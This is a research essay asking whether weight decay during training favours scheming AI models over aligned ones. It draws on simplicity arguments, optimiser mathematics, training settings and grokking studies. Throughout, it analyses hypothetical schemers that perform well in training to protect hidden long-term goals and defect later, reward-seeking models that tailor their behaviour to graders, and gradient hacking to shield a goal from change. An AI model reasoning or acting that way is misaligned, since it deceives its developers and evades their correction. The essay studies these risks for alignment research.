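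Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But on some theories, the probability that training selects a model halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume this rule. Hubinger said that a 10-bit disadvantage for aligned models would be fairly good news, while a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamental change in training methods. He was unsure of the real figure but said he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction.

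Weight decay adds a complication, because it penalises the size of weights and not the number of bits. Suppose a network represents a concept by a signal of strength m, and a goal works only if the planner receives a signal of strength 1. A single pointer weight g that reads the concept must satisfy gm = 1, so its squared norm is

g² = 1/m².

This formula doesn't depend on the complexity of the concept. If a network represents pleasure and wabi-sabi with equally strong signals, making either one its goal incurs the same penalty. A concept with a signal twice as strong incurs a quarter of the penalty. In this simple model, weight decay therefore favours goals that the network represents strongly, which need not be the ones with the shortest descriptions.

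Carlsmith remarks that if training selected hard for simple goals and its path didn't affect the result, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to the training tasks. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, an agent that had only ever collected gold coins would end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical, and most accounts of scheming instead describe a model that wants something related to its training, such as gold objects for all time. This could be because concepts that matter in training take less parameter norm to pursue, but then the intended goal and the reward would take less too, since they matter in training more than almost anything else.

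### What a schemer must know about its training

A schemer also has to aim at what training rewards, though only as a means. Robert Kirk, in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that Hubinger's comparison overlooks this. To plan for high reward, a schemer needs a full account of the training objective in its world model and a way to refer to it. If this makes its world model larger than the aligned model's, Hubinger is wrong to assume that the two are equal. If the aligned model has the same world model, its goal can use the same reference and may then be penalised no more than the schemer's goal.

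Hubinger's talk contains a possible answer, which is that a schemer infers the objective afresh in each episode, so its weights don't need to store it. But an aligned model could do the same if it stored only the instruction to find out what is wanted. Hubinger's remaining argument is that this instruction has to specify whose wishes count. A schemer doesn't need to store that, because it can infer whichever answer protects its goal.

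That difference matters most when the reward is inaccurate. A schemer needs to identify what training actually rewards, and a model that reused this reference as its own goal would care about the reward, not necessarily about what the developers intended. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes reward-seeking models, which form a picture of their grader and adjust their behaviour to suit it. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect some other objective. Kirk's objection therefore works best as an argument that schemers have no norm advantage over models that value reward for its own sake. It shows that they have no such advantage over aligned models only if rewarded behaviour and intended behaviour coincide.

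### Whether a goal is a separate part

Subtracting everything except the goals also assumes that a model's goal can change without its planning changing. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this. Developers usually get better results from training a whole network for a task than from assembling it out of reusable modules. A planner that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and forgo shortcuts that would help with that goal. The essay therefore predicts that networks will learn behaviours suited to particular situations, and it treats goals as a convenient summary of those behaviours. On this view, a network given a simpler goal would have to relearn much of what it does, so a lower norm for the goal alone would be little evidence about the total norm.

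This objection is strongest for models that do one job. A model that does many kinds of long tasks under changing instructions needs planning skills that transfer from one aim to another, although those skills may still be entangled with a few deeper motives.

AI Optimists also argue that the simplicity argument would predict that networks memorise their training data, yet they usually generalise. A network that memorised its training data could do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. Carlsmith replied that the parallel fails, because fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule is not intuitively simple. A schemer makes no such switch in its goals, which stay the same before and after it defects.

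However, he agreed that simplicity arguments for scheming are weak, and thought that the extra thinking scheming requires matters more than any saving from a simpler goal. Estimates of how likely scheming is vary widely. AI Optimists put the chance that schemers emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, while Hubinger, in a discussion of his talk, put it at about 90 per cent for reinforcement learning in complex environments if developers kept scaling up indefinitely.

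### Goals that drift during training

Weight decay may also change the goal of a model that is already scheming. A schemer whose goal is to make paperclips behaves the same way in training as one whose goal is to make staples, so the reward gradient doesn't preserve either goal. Hubinger says that at this stage a model's goals have crystallised, except for "regularization updates", meaning changes from penalties such as weight decay. A schemer's goal could therefore gradually shift from paperclips to staples if the staples goal could be encoded with a smaller parameter norm.

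Weight decay may well not favour schemers. An aligned goal and a scheming goal would both use concepts that the model already has, so there may be almost no difference in norm for weight decay to act on. Even where there is a difference, an L2 penalty tends to spread a job over several weights instead of concentrating it in the single option with the smallest norm.

A small calculation shows how. Let g₁ and g₂ be the weights that point at paperclips and staples, and suppose that the network represents staples twice as strongly. The model behaves well in training as long as its combined long-term motivation is strong enough:

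g₁ + 2g₂ = 1.

A schemer whose only goal is paperclips has g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, for a squared norm of 1. One whose only goal is staples has g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 0.5, for a squared norm of 0.25. The squared norm reaches its minimum of 0.2 at g₁ = 0.2 and g₂ = 0.4. Weight decay would move the paperclip schemer to this point as slowly as it shrinks an unused weight. Four fifths of the schemer's motivation would then come from staples and one fifth from paperclips.

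The same calculation gives the counting argument a form that suits weight decay. Suppose the model keeps its scheming reasoning anyway because other tasks use it, and motives simply add up. If the network represents the intended goal with strength 3 and a hundred unintended long-term goals with strength 1 each, the smallest norm gives the intended goal a share of

3² / (3² + 100 × 1²) = 9/109,

or about 8 per cent. The intended goal is the cheapest of all, but the others outweigh it by their number. This would require a network to build pointers to a hundred goals that it never had, and to pursue them all at once. A planner that can pursue only one goal at a time would not behave like this, and might not move smoothly from one goal to another either.

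Reward holds an aligned model's goal in place only where training tests it. If weight decay alters the goal in a way that causes mistakes in training, the gradient corrects the change, but nothing corrects a change that would cause mistakes only in situations that never come up. The post from OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of learning to detect signs of disease. The shortcut worked on the training data, so training did not correct it. An aligned model that values honesty could likewise drift towards saying whatever a grader would accept, if that took less parameter norm to encode and the grader caught every lie in training.

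Weight decay could therefore undermine alignment as well as scheming. An aligned model that foresaw the drift could warn its developers, who could try to exempt the relevant weights from the penalty. The model would have to understand the problem early enough, and the developers would have to find those weights, which would be very difficult with current methods. A schemer would have to protect its goal by itself, for example by arranging its computation so that any change to the goal also made its performance worse. AI safety researchers call this gradient hacking, and it would be hard for a model to do.

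A model that drifts from the intended goal doesn't necessarily become a schemer. A model that learns to please its grader within each episode is misaligned, but it has no reason to wait for a later opportunity. For weight decay to turn an aligned model into a schemer, the lower-norm goal must also extend beyond the episode, and the model must realise that doing well in training serves that goal. Kirk doubts that lengthening a goal is easy, because a model must be able to plan over long periods before a long-term goal can guide it, and some useful short-term aims, such as finishing up as a task nears its end, depend on timing.

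A schemer could also lose its goal by the route Carlsmith mentions, in which a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" becomes a goal in itself. Even a small reduction in norm might cause this over a long training run, as long as each update moved the weights in the same direction. But if the planner derives the conclusion afresh each time, as Hubinger supposes, there is no stored conclusion to turn into a goal, and training would have to add the new goal to the weights before it could remove anything. A model that did change in this way would be a reward-seeker, and not necessarily aligned.

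Carlsmith points out that expected drift also weakens a schemer's reason to behave well, since a model has little incentive to protect its goal by playing along if it knows training will replace that goal with a simpler one anyway. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replies that the model might reason that training could favour models with its goal, in which case it should also perform well. Carlsmith answers that a model which can tell its goal is not the simplest has no reason to expect this. So a strong tendency for goals to drift would make it harder to explain why a model without the simplest goal would start scheming, though a model that already had the simplest goal could scheme without expecting to lose it.

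The case that weight decay favours schemers requires some unintended long-term goal to take less norm than the intended one in a network that already understands both. The difference must exceed whatever norm the scheming reasoning adds, and training must be able to reach the lower-norm goal without a large loss of reward on the way. The case that drift turns schemers into aligned models requires a path from scheming to the intended goal, not just to a desire for reward, and training data varied enough to keep the model there.

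## The case that weight decay is too weak or too indirect to decide the matter

Even if an aligned model and a schemer differ in norm, weight decay may well not determine which one training produces. The difference could be too small to outweigh even a slight gap in reward. Weight decay may also affect the norm of large models differently than the L2 formula suggests, because those models use optimisers and layers that the formula doesn't account for.

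### The break-even condition

Suppose that model a has the smaller norm and model b has the lower loss, which in reinforcement learning means the higher reward. The L2 objective prefers a only if

F(a) − F(b) < (λ/2)(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²).

The size of the right side matters because real ties are only approximate.

Take λ = 0.0001 and give b an extra n weights, each of size 0.01. Each one adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the squared norm, so the penalty on b is larger by

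(0.0001 / 2) × 0.0001 × n = 0.000000005 × n.

A million extra weights add 0.005, and fifty add 0.00000025. (A million was Carlsmith's ceiling for the parameters that a concept such as honesty takes up. Fifty was his rough figure for what a schemer saves by having a goal that is easier to point at.)

If the reward is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, a penalty of 0.005 is equivalent to one failure in 200 episodes, and a penalty of 0.00000025 to one in four million. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of just over 100 million episodes for a large open-weight language model, where one failure in four million comes to about 25 episodes. A schemer that lost more than that by thinking about when to defect would have the worse objective despite its simpler goal.

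Whether weight decay can decide the matter therefore depends on how much machinery scheming needs. If a schemer has to build a module with millions of weights, the penalty could outweigh a noticeable loss of reward. If the schemer reuses a planner that the model already has and differs from the aligned model only in a pointer, almost anything else about the two models matters more than the penalty.

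Counting weights may even overstate the penalty in a large network. If k weights receive copies of the same signal and contribute equally to the same output, each needs only 1/k of the magnitude that a single weight would need. Their combined squared norm is k × (1/k)² = 1/k of the single weight's, so ten weights would incur a tenth of the penalty.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

Developers rarely train large models by plain gradient descent. Many use AdamW, which builds on an optimiser called Adam. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a parameter with tiny gradients moves about as far in a step as one with large gradients. Under Adam, an L2 penalty would go through the same division, because it is part of the gradient. AdamW applies the decay separately:

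w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu,

where u is the rescaled gradient.

A weight comes to rest under this rule when u = −λw. The rescaled gradient is seldom much larger than 1, so a weight cannot rest much further from zero than 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a version of this for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. If AdamW converges, it reaches a point that meets the standard conditions for a minimum of the original loss, with the single restriction that no weight exceeds 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is a thousand times the size of the weights in the example above. Two models that both minimise the loss within that limit both meet the conditions, whatever their norms. (*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) arrives at the same limit for AdamW but does not establish that the optimiser converges.)

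AdamW still favors some equally good solutions over others, but not the same ones as an L2 penalty. In the earlier example of a schemer that can want paperclips or staples, the model behaves well in training as long as g₁ + 2g₂ = 1. The gradient for g₂ is always twice the gradient for g₁, but Adam divides each by its own typical size, so both weights receive the same gradient update. Only weight decay changes the difference between them, shrinking it to zero. AdamW therefore ends at g₁ = g₂ = 1/3, with a squared norm of 0.222 instead of the minimum of 0.2.

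Staples then supply two thirds of the schemer's motivation instead of four fifths. In the version with one well-represented intended goal and a hundred unintended ones, the intended goal's share drops from about 8 per cent to about 3 per cent (3/103). Decay still spreads the motivation over many goals, but comparing squared norms gives the wrong shares.

### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

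Large language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations passing through them to a standard size. If the output of a weight matrix W goes straight into such a layer, multiplying all of W by a positive number has no effect on what the network computes: f(αW) = f(W). Researchers call such a matrix scale-invariant. Writing U for the optimiser's update, one step with decay gives

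f((1 − ηλ)W − ηU) = f(W − η′U), where η′ = η/(1 − ηλ),

relative size of the step = η‖U‖ / ‖W‖.

The first line shows that a step with decay produces the same function as a step without decay at a slightly higher learning rate. The second shows that over many such steps, each update turns the matrix further as decay shrinks W, because under Adam the size of U hardly depends on the size of W. For these matrices, decay in effect controls the learning rate.

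*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026), a preliminary draft, argues that once a network fits its training data, the gradient vanishes and decay only shrinks the matrix without changing its direction, so the function does not change. Li trained a small network with normalised attention on 40 per cent of the cases in an addition task. With ordinary decay, its accuracy on the remaining cases was still below 50 per cent after 3,000 steps, but it passed 95 per cent with a penalty that removes a matrix's weakest directions. Ordinary decay succeeded when Li used more data and a stronger penalty, so it still had some effect on the network as a whole.

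There is a further difficulty for any argument that compares norms. Random updates tend to enlarge a matrix and decay shrinks it, so its size settles where the two balance. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, assumes that the updates are independent of the weights and obtains

average ‖W‖² ≈ ηC / (2λ),

where C is the average squared size of an update. Nothing on the right side describes what the network computes. An aligned model and a schemer that came out of training with the same settings would have about the same norm in these matrices, and the penalty would have no difference to act on.

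The formula is an idealisation. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin (2026) solves a small normalised model exactly and finds that a constant learning rate and constant decay produce recurring swings instead of a steady balance. Reflection AI's tuning experiments still support the broader point that the size of the norm matters little. When the company varied the predicted norm from half to 1.4 times its starting value and held the relative step fixed, the loss on held-out text stayed generally flat.

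This argument is limited because many matrices are not scale-invariant. Chou notes that most layers in the Llama 3 architecture do not feed directly into normalisation, and output layers generally do not. In a small network studied in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay shrank two scale-invariant layers far more than the output layer, whose size does affect the result.

Scale invariance applies to a matrix as a whole, so decay can still change the function by shrinking entries that training ignores relative to those it keeps renewing. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates, with decay setting how far back the average reaches. On this view, decay removes what training no longer reinforces. It would erode a defection routine that training never uses, but it would not favor whichever of two motives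 has the lower norm when both are in use.

### What decay does in language models

If decay mainly controls the learning rate, a suitable learning-rate schedule should be able to replace it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a language model with 124 million parameters in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024). They trained it for 50,000 steps with the decay coefficient λ set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the runs with decay finished with lower training loss. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at each step so that its ratio to the weight norm matched the runs with decay. The loss curves coincided throughout training.

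The match held only when the researchers used 32-bit precision. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, the runs without weight decay diverged. At a higher learning rate and with longer texts, all three 16-bit runs without decay diverged late in training, and adding decay prevented this. The gap between training loss and loss on new text was close to zero even without decay, so overfitting was not the issue.

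In a companion experiment on image classifiers, D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks with the same decay coefficient but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and norm, and therefore the same L2 objective, but made different numbers of errors on new images, so something other than the objective determined which solution each network reached.

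Later work on language models supports the learning-rate account. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied decay to a 162-million-parameter model for only the first tenth of training and measured the relative size of every step, as reported in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They then trained new models with all norms held fixed and replayed those step sizes. This improved the final loss by 0.022 to 0.023 compared with replaying step sizes from a run without decay. The difference between the original runs was 0.017.

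Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, compared ordinary decay with decay that fades as the learning rate falls, in models of up to 932 million parameters. With fading decay, the largest model matched the best loss of the ordinary run in about 30 per cent fewer steps. It finished with a lower loss and with weights more than five times as large.

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write "seldom". Later results support "seldom". In tests on conventional language models with a billion parameters, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that removing decay sped up training when the text was used once, but badly damaged the model when the same text was used 96 times. Current pretraining is much closer to the first case. Reflection AI, for example, trained its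 model on its data 1.7 times on average. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues find that decay also reduces overfitting, restrains the attention matrices and makes later fine-tuning more effective, so it changes what a network learns as well as how fast.

None of these results settles the question about schemers. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that a learning-rate schedule can reproduce the effect of weight decay on the loss curve. But an aligned model and a scheming model in a reward tie have the same loss by definition, so loss can't distinguish them. The experiment doesn't show whether the runs with decay and the runs with the schedule built the same circuits.

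### Decay settings in current practice

Han and colleagues describe a weight decay of λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining. According to Apte, open recipes for large models have largely converged on the same value, combined with Muon, an optimiser that updates whole matrices and makes each update about equally strong in every direction. The optimiser multiplies λ by the learning rate to get the fraction by which the weights shrink at each step. Reflection AI instead reports this shrinkage per step, which peaks at 0.00018 and would correspond to a λ of about 0.24 in the usual convention.

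For reinforcement learning, research papers report much weaker decay. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) and *From Stimuli to Minds* (2025) both use a learning rate of 0.000001 and λ = 0.01. The first did not tune the optimiser for its task. *ABC* (2026) uses the same learning rate with no decay. Reflection AI's account of its reinforcement learning run gives no decay coefficient.

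The table compares half-lives with run lengths. The last column assumes that the weight receives no gradient at all.

| Run | Peak shrinkage per step | Half-life at the peak | Length of run | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, pretraining | 0.00018 | 3,800 steps | 473,000 steps | about 1 part in 10¹⁴ |
| Apte, largest model, ordinary decay | 0.00048 | 1,400 steps | 376,000 steps | about 1 part in 10⁴³ |
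| *From Stimuli to Minds*, reinforcement learning | 0.00000001 | 69 million steps | 315 steps | 99.9997 per cent |

Weight decay therefore has ample time to erase unused weights during pretraining, but almost none during reinforcement learning at these settings. Even 100,000 steps of reinforcement learning would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1 per cent.

Weight decay can also be much weaker late in pretraining. Reflection AI makes decay proportional to the square of the learning rate, which falls almost to zero by the end. As a result, an unused weight shrinks to about one-eleventh of its size over the second half of pretraining, but by only 9 per cent over the last quarter and 0.1 per cent over the last tenth. Thinking Machines Lab used a similar rule for its Inkling model, which was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka.

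This is a problem for the view that decay removes schemers. A schemer needs to understand its own situation and pursue long-term goals. A model probably develops the first ability late in pretraining and the second mostly in reinforcement learning, and decay is weakest in those two periods. Decay could still shape which concepts and planning abilities the model takes into reinforcement learning, but it would do so before there was a choice between an aligned model and a schemer.

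Some developers may also drop the weight decay coefficient. *MuonGS* (2026) tests two optimisers that control the size of the weights without a separate decay setting. An optimiser that held every norm fixed, as Arefin and colleagues did in their replays, would leave no norm differences to break a tie.

### Path dependence and slack

Even a large difference in norm between an aligned model and a scheming one matters only if training can move gradually from one to the other, and the order in which the model learns things may prevent that. Suppose a model learns the intended goal early, before it can plan far enough ahead to scheme. Acting on that goal earns reward, so the gradient keeps it in place. By the time the model understands training well enough for a different long-term goal to earn the same reward, there is no particular reason for its goal to change. By the same reasoning, a model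 that starts scheming first would keep its goal too.

Arefin and colleagues show that the effect of weight decay depends on when it is applied. They trained models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, applying decay for a tenth of the run. Compared with no decay, applying it at the start led to a lower final loss, while applying it from the 60 per cent mark led to a higher one.

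In another 1.4-billion-parameter run, they applied decay for the first 44 per cent of training. When the decay stopped, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of an undecayed model. It caught up after 73 per cent of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower. At the end, more than 15,000 steps after the decay had stopped, its weights were still only 60–66 per cent of the undecayed size. These experiments measured loss and norm, not motives, but they show that the order of events earlier in training still affects the final weights long afterwards.

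Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how little pressure training puts on a model to earn the last bit of available reward. If there is plenty of slack, training can produce a model that does slightly worse than the best one, and a small disadvantage of scheming may be indistinguishable from noise. An advantage worth 0.00000025 clearly seems small enough for this to happen. Reflection AI found that it needed a change of more than 5 per cent in compute efficiency to distinguish an improvement to its training recipe from random variation.

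However, a small force can still have an effect despite noise, because random pushes partly cancel out while a steady pull in one direction adds up. This is how decay can slowly move a network among solutions that fit equally well. The effect depends on how strong the pull is relative to the noise and how long it lasts.

Under Adam, updates to a single weight typically have a size of about 1 before the optimiser multiplies them by the learning rate. If the updates are pure noise, then by Chou's formula the weight's average square settles near η/(2λ). At η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1 this is 0.0005, so the weight's typical size is about 0.022, more than twice the size of the weights in the break-even example.

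An unused weight will not necessarily shrink to zero. If its gradient is tiny but not exactly zero, Adam magnifies the gradient, and noise keeps the weight at around 0.02. A dormant circuit still disappears, because the values that encoded it fade and random ones replace them, but the norm may barely change when this happens. In that case, the norm is a poor measure of how much circuitry a model contains, and the difference that the break-even formula relies on may not exist.

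### Raising the penalty

The right side of the break-even condition is proportional to λ, so developers could make any difference in norm decisive by raising λ enough. But training would then remove nearly everything the network knows, because the penalty applies to useful weights as well. For fifty weights of size 0.01 to add 0.005 to the penalty, λ would have to rise 20,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 2. A network with a billion weights of that size has a squared norm of 100,000, so its penalty at λ = 2 would be 100,000, while the loss of a language model is typically a few units at most.

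Smaller increases are tolerable and sometimes beneficial. Han and colleagues trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with AdamW at many values of λ. Below 0.1, decay barely changed the loss on held-out text. Between 0.1 and 3 it helped or hurt depending on the model, and at 10 it made the loss substantially worse. The best λ for loss was between 0.5 and 1.0 in runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, but 0.1 in a run with 140.

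The best weight decay for performance after fine-tuning was often higher, at 1.0 in the shorter runs and 0.3 in the longer one. One fine-tuning task trained models to avoid harmful answers, so stronger decay might make a model easier to correct. But a model that adapts more readily would presumably also pick up unintended motives more readily.

In other comparisons, too, there is less room to raise weight decay as runs get longer. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), most runs with λ = 0.5 beat those with 0.1 at every length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens. *Muown* (2026) found that 0.1 worked best with Muon among four values from 0.01 to 0.3. Frontier models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a tenfold increase in weight decay would probably reduce their capability somewhat. It would also make the advantage of a fifty-weight difference only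 ten times larger, which is still negligible.

Developers cannot strengthen weight decay without affecting the rest of training, and part of the harm comes from the limit that decay sets on the weights. Apte proves that with constant decay λ, Muon eventually keeps the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the most it can stretch any input, at or below 1/λ. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10. At λ = 1 a matrix could not stretch any input, so a network that relied on stretching would have to reach a different solution or end up with a higher loss. Stronger decay also raises the effective learning rate. In Reflection AI's analysis, the relative step size settles at √(2λ), where λ here is the shrinkage per step, so a tenfold increase in λ makes each relative step about three times as large.

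Weight decay would also have to be strong late in training to work against a schemer that appears late, but late decay raised the final loss in the experiments by Arefin and colleagues. The strong decay that helped in their runs came early, when a model could hardly be scheming yet.

In reinforcement learning, weight decay is weak mainly because the learning rate is low. To halve an unused weight within 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, λ would have to be about 69. AdamW could then hardly sustain a weight larger than 1/69, or about 0.014, however useful it was, and training would erase much of what the model had learned in pretraining. A higher learning rate would allow a smaller λ, but *ABC* found that performance often collapsed at larger learning rates.

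## Grokking as evidence that weight decay selects between circuits

Grokking is the clearest evidence that weight decay can move a network from one way of doing a task to another. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only later learns to answer new questions correctly. The memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data, just as an aligned model and a schemer would both earn full reward. In small networks, researchers can tell the two solutions apart and follow them through training.

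### Learning modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder after dividing 120 by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient λ of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass through the data. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent.

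The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and whole turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, which is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k, which the paper calls key frequencies. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, and at wrong answers the cosines partly cancel. When the researchers deleted everything except these five frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead deleted the directions that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than guessing.

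Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the general circuit formed. Deleting its frequencies increasingly damaged the network's answers to the training questions, but accuracy on new questions had not yet improved. The sum of the squared weights fell during this time, then fell more sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost the memorising circuit and accuracy on new questions jumped. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase cleanup and attribute it to weight decay, because the general circuit can do the whole task with smaller weights.

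In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and the general circuit did not form. Decay therefore seems to help build the general circuit as well as remove the memorising one. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking at two of the three settings the researchers tried, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did.

The strength of the decay mostly determines how long the switch takes. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together. They grokked addition after about 13,000 steps at λ = 1 and about 98,000 at λ = 0.1, but never at λ = 0. Across the five non-zero settings, the delay was roughly proportional to 1/λ, with λ times the number of steps staying between about 8,000 and 13,000. Too much decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026),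 a 12,000-parameter network learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20 per cent of runs without decay, 90 per cent at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. The best value also depends heavily on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that a transformer trained with AdamW needed a λ 5,000 times larger than a simpler network trained with plain gradient descent.

### Circuit efficiency

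Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this picture into a general theory. They suppose that a network can fit its training data with either memorising circuits or generalising circuits. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces for a given parameter norm. In their theory, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

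The usual loss for such tasks is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Once the network gets every training question right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 raises that probability, so the loss can keep falling but never reaches zero. Weight decay opposes this growth because larger logits need larger weights. A network that has memorised its data can still reduce both the loss and the size of its weights by shifting from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one, which produces equally large logits with smaller weights.

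Varma and colleagues tested whether these ingredients suffice by simulating two lookup tables. One table gives the right answer to every question. The other is right on the training questions and confidently wrong on the rest. The logits are a weighted sum of the two,

logit = w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table),

and each strength is the product of two trainable numbers. One of the pair starts at zero. The other starts at 0.005 for the generalising table and at 1 for the memorising table, so the generalising table grows much more slowly. At equal strength, the memorising table has twice the norm.

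The simulated network fitted its training data early. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, and then replaced the other table. When the researchers made the generalising table less efficient, by giving it a norm of 4 against 2, it never grew and the network never generalised. When both tables started on equal terms, the network generalised without delay. The simulation shows that these assumptions can produce grokking, but only real training runs can show whether real networks satisfy them.

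### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store something for nearly every new training example, so the norm it needs grows with the dataset. A generalising circuit already gets the new example right and does not need to change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for very small datasets, and generalising should be more efficient above some critical size. Varma and colleagues confirmed the two trends separately. When they isolated memorisation by training networks on random answers, the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples. It did not rise in networks that had learned the general algorithm from large datasets. Both measurements varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

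The theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on λ, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally. A stronger penalty would only make the switch faster. Another of the theory's predictions, which nobody had tested, was that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if its training continues on too few examples.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions of the modular addition task, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 questions, with seven subset sizes and ten runs for each. Accuracy on the other questions stayed high with the larger subsets but fell to nearly zero with the smallest, an effect they call ungrokking. Accuracy on the training questions remained perfect. The results were nearly the same for different values of λ, the strength of weight decay. They found the same effect in many of nine other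 arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

A network trained on a dataset near the critical size might also end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. This was harder to produce. Of the 200 networks they trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended in this state, and others stayed there for a long time before moving on. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 per cent accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly, and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues guess that training had found a still more efficient general circuit.

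The critical size depends on a network's training history as well as the task. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70 per cent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. What a network learned first therefore affects which circuit it ends up with, even after very long training, as path dependence would predict. Other tasks also have a threshold. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that a network doing arithmetic in base 8 generalised promptly with 8,000 training integers but slowly or incompletely with 4,000. In base 6 the boundary was near 500.

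### When a penalty selects one circuit

A more efficient circuit may not take over completely, because an L2 penalty can also divide the work between circuits, as in the example of a schemer that wants both paperclips and staples. The outcome depends on how many weights a signal passes through in succession.

Suppose a circuit is a chain of L weights, and its strength s is their product. The average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so

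w₁² + w₂² + … + w_L² ≥ L·s^(2/L),

with equality when all the weights have the same size. This is the smallest squared norm that a chain of strength s can have. Now let two equally efficient circuits with no weights in common share a total strength of 1.

| Weights in each chain | One circuit does everything | Each does half | What the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | An even split |
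| L = 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| L = 3 | 3 | 3.78 | One circuit |

When each circuit has one weight, weight decay penalizes the square of that weight, so splitting the work across several circuits gives a lower total norm. If each circuit is a chain of three weights, most of the norm is needed just to have a working chain, so a second chain adds norm unnecessarily.

Varma and colleagues prove a more general version. In their model, circuit i at strength s has squared norm P_i²·s^(2/κ), where P_i is its norm at strength 1 and κ plays the role of L. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution uses only the most efficient circuits. If κ is less than 2, every circuit has some strength, proportional to P_i raised to the power −2κ/(2 − κ). Their simulation used κ = 1.2 and gave the memorising table twice the generalising table's norm at strength 1, so at the optimum the memorising table has an eighth of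 the generalising table's strength, or a ninth of the total.

The team had expected real circuits to follow this power law between norm and output. One of the researchers later wrote, in an online discussion of the paper, that almost every piece of evidence seemed to falsify it, although they might have failed to account for confounders. For example, a network trained on random answers may not memorise in the same way as a network that is about to grok. Semi-grokking is also hard to reconcile with the formula, because a signal in these transformers passes through more than two weight matrices. Under the formula, training should then settle on a single circuit, yet some networks settled on a mixture. The formula is best treated as a guide to which kinds of behaviour a norm penalty can produce.

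One of those behaviours matters a great deal for schemers. At L = 3, an established circuit can resist a more efficient newcomer. Let the newcomer need only half the squared norm at full strength, and let x be its share of the work. The total is

3(1 − x)^(2/3) + 1.5x^(2/3),

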